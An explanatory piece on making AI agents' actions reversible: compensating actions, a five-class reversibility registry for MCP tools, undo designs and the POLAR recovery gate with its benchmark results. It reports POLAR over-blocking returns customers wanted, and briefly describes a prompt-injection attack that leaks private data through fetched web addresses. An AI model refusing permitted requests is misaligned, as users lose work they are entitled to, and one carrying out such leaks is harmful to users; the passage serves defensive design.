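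*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to groups of AI agents that plan together. According to *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), SagaLLM generates the compensating actions when it builds the plan and runs them in reverse order if a step fails. Preparing them early is sensible because a job that lacks a compensating action can then be stopped before anyone pays for anything. But a language model writes the recovery logic, so it may include a refund that the service doesn't offer. A team should check each compensating action against the real service, including its fees and deadlines.

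The survey *Always-On Agents* criticizes designs like SagaLLM for assuming that a compensating action exists. These designs fail when an external effect is irreversible. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offered any form of rollback.

Anyone who requests an undo should see what it won't reverse. *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes a preview for agents that operate programs through their screens. The preview lists the steps the software can restore and marks those it can't automatically compensate for. For the training day, it might show that the $300 will be refunded but a $20 cancellation fee won't.

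### Five classes of reversibility

The last choice is to ask a person before the call. Asking about everything would make the agent slow and teach people to approve without reading, so the software needs a rule for when to ask. Waghmare and Sufi base theirs on five Reversibility Classes. They also compiled a registry that assigns a class to each of 536 tools on 20 MCP servers:

| Class | What recovery involves | Suggested policy | Tools |
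|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing to recover | Act alone | 333 (62.1%) |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded state that no outsider has seen | Act, then notify | 31 (5.8%) |
| R2, compensable | A known further action with a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | 18 (3.4%) |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | 39 (7.3%) |
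| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or compensate the effect | Never act without explicit authorization | 115 (21.5%) |

A tool that the registry doesn't cover normally counts as R4. Changes to access rights count as R3 even when changing them back is easy. A confirmed capture can move a tool to R1, but it can never lower the class of a disclosure.

Whether an action is R3 or R4 can depend on facts that nobody knows at the time. At midnight, Grigorev had good reason to think his deletion was irreversible. Half an hour later, AWS found the snapshot, so the data could be recovered, though with difficulty.

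The percentages are draft judgments, made with AI assistance, about one collection of tools. They don't measure how often agents take irreversible actions, because a tool that agents call a thousand times a day counts the same as one that nobody uses.

The registry's labels are uncertain. Sufi rated 148 tools, mostly by approving batches of ratings that an AI had proposed. Only 75 ratings matched the registry, while 67 were higher and six were lower. The sample included all 31 tools that the registry calls restorable, but Sufi put only two tools in that class. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about whether outsiders might see a change and who could reverse it. The match rate doesn't estimate the registry's accuracy, because the sample deliberately included many tools from the rarer classes and Sufi, a co-author, saw the AI's suggestions. The disagreement does suggest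 that a team should write down its assumptions before it lets an agent act on an R1 label.

### What MCP's own hints leave out

MCP already lets a server attach hints to its tools. They indicate whether a tool only reads, whether it can destroy data and whether it deals with the outside world. Waghmare and Sufi converted these hints into classes:

| Hints | Class |
|---|---|
| Only reads | R0 |
| Writes, and deals with the outside world | R4 |
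| Writes only within a closed system, without destroying data | R1 |
| Writes only within a closed system, and can destroy data | R3 |

No combination of MCP hints gives R2, because MCP has no hint for compensation. A booking that the customer can cancel for $20 gets the same hints as one that nobody can cancel.

For 118 of the 481 tools with comparable hints, the class based on the hints differed from the one in the registry. It was higher for 85 tools and lower for 33. In 61 cases, the difference would change whether the software asks for approval. In 20 of them, the agent could act without approval under the hints but would need it under the registry. Ten of those 20 tools were listed as irreversible in the registry but marked read-only in their hints. The registry is a draft, so either the hints or the registry may be wrong in a given case. MCP also includes a warning to clients not to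 trust hints from untrusted servers.

Even a tool that only reads can disclose data. Fetching a web page sends the page's address to an outside server, and an attacker can trick the agent into putting private data in that address. Waghmare and Sufi's software therefore treats such calls as R4 once the agent has read any data, unless the destination is on an approved list. They tested this rule on recorded runs, including 29 successful attacks in which they could identify the harmful action. The software would have asked for approval before all 29, compared with 18 for a simple rule that asked before every write. Over 1,209 ordinary runs, it would have asked 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for the simple rule. Nobody answered these requests, so the replay doesn't show how many attacks a person would have stopped.

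### Undo that a service declares, or that an outsider derives

Handling such actions would be easier if services stated how to undo their own operations. *NaSh*, the 2025 proposal for calls that return an "undo context" along with any time limit, also suggests that a service's developer write a matching "undo" routine for each operation. Some routines would reverse the action but not the payment. If an agent rented 100 servers by mistake, the undo could shut them down, but the company would still owe money for the hour they ran. Some operations would have no undo, and the service would say so.

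The service's developer is the best person to write such a routine, because only the developer knows about the service's hidden countdowns and linked records. But *NaSh* is a design, and it depends on thousands of companies doing extra work. Its undo context also arrives with the response, after the agent has acted. The agent needs to know the time limit and fees before the call to decide whether to ask for approval.

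POLAR works with services as they are. A human curator describes the tools in advance, using five kinds of relation:

| Relation | Score |
|---|---|
| Another tool is its exact inverse | The curator's confidence, up to 1 |
| It is reversible while some condition holds | The confidence if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool compensates for it, with some loss | Confidence × (1 − loss) |
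| It uses something up for good | 0 |
| It has an effect outside the system | 0 |

Before a call, POLAR looks up these relations, checks the conditions against the current data and puts together a sequence of recovery steps. The score of the sequence is that of its weakest step:

score = min(score of step 1, …, score of step *n*)

POLAR blocks the call if it finds no complete recovery sequence or if the sequence scores below 0.80. Suppose the sequence has two steps, an exact inverse that scores 1 and a cancellation with a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 0.2. The cancellation scores 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72. The sequence's score is its lowest step score, so POLAR blocks the call. The minimum is better than an average here because several easy steps could raise the average above the threshold even if another step were impossible.

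Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. It raised the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. On the airline tasks, four of the six models improved by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the shop tasks, five of the six did worse, and the score of gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.46 to 0.21. POLAR most often blocked returns and exchanges there, which customers often want. Because an irreversible action can be what the user asked for, a low score for an action is a better reason to ask for confirmation than to refuse.

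The recovery sequences may not explain the gains. The airline had no exact inverses, so when Kang and colleagues removed every other relation, POLAR blocked almost every change. One model's score still rose by 0.087, about as much as the 0.080 it gained with all the relations that allow recovery. Kang and colleagues also never ran the recovery sequences, so a high score shows only that the curator's description contains a way to recover. A team should run such a sequence on test data before relying on it, as with any other undo.
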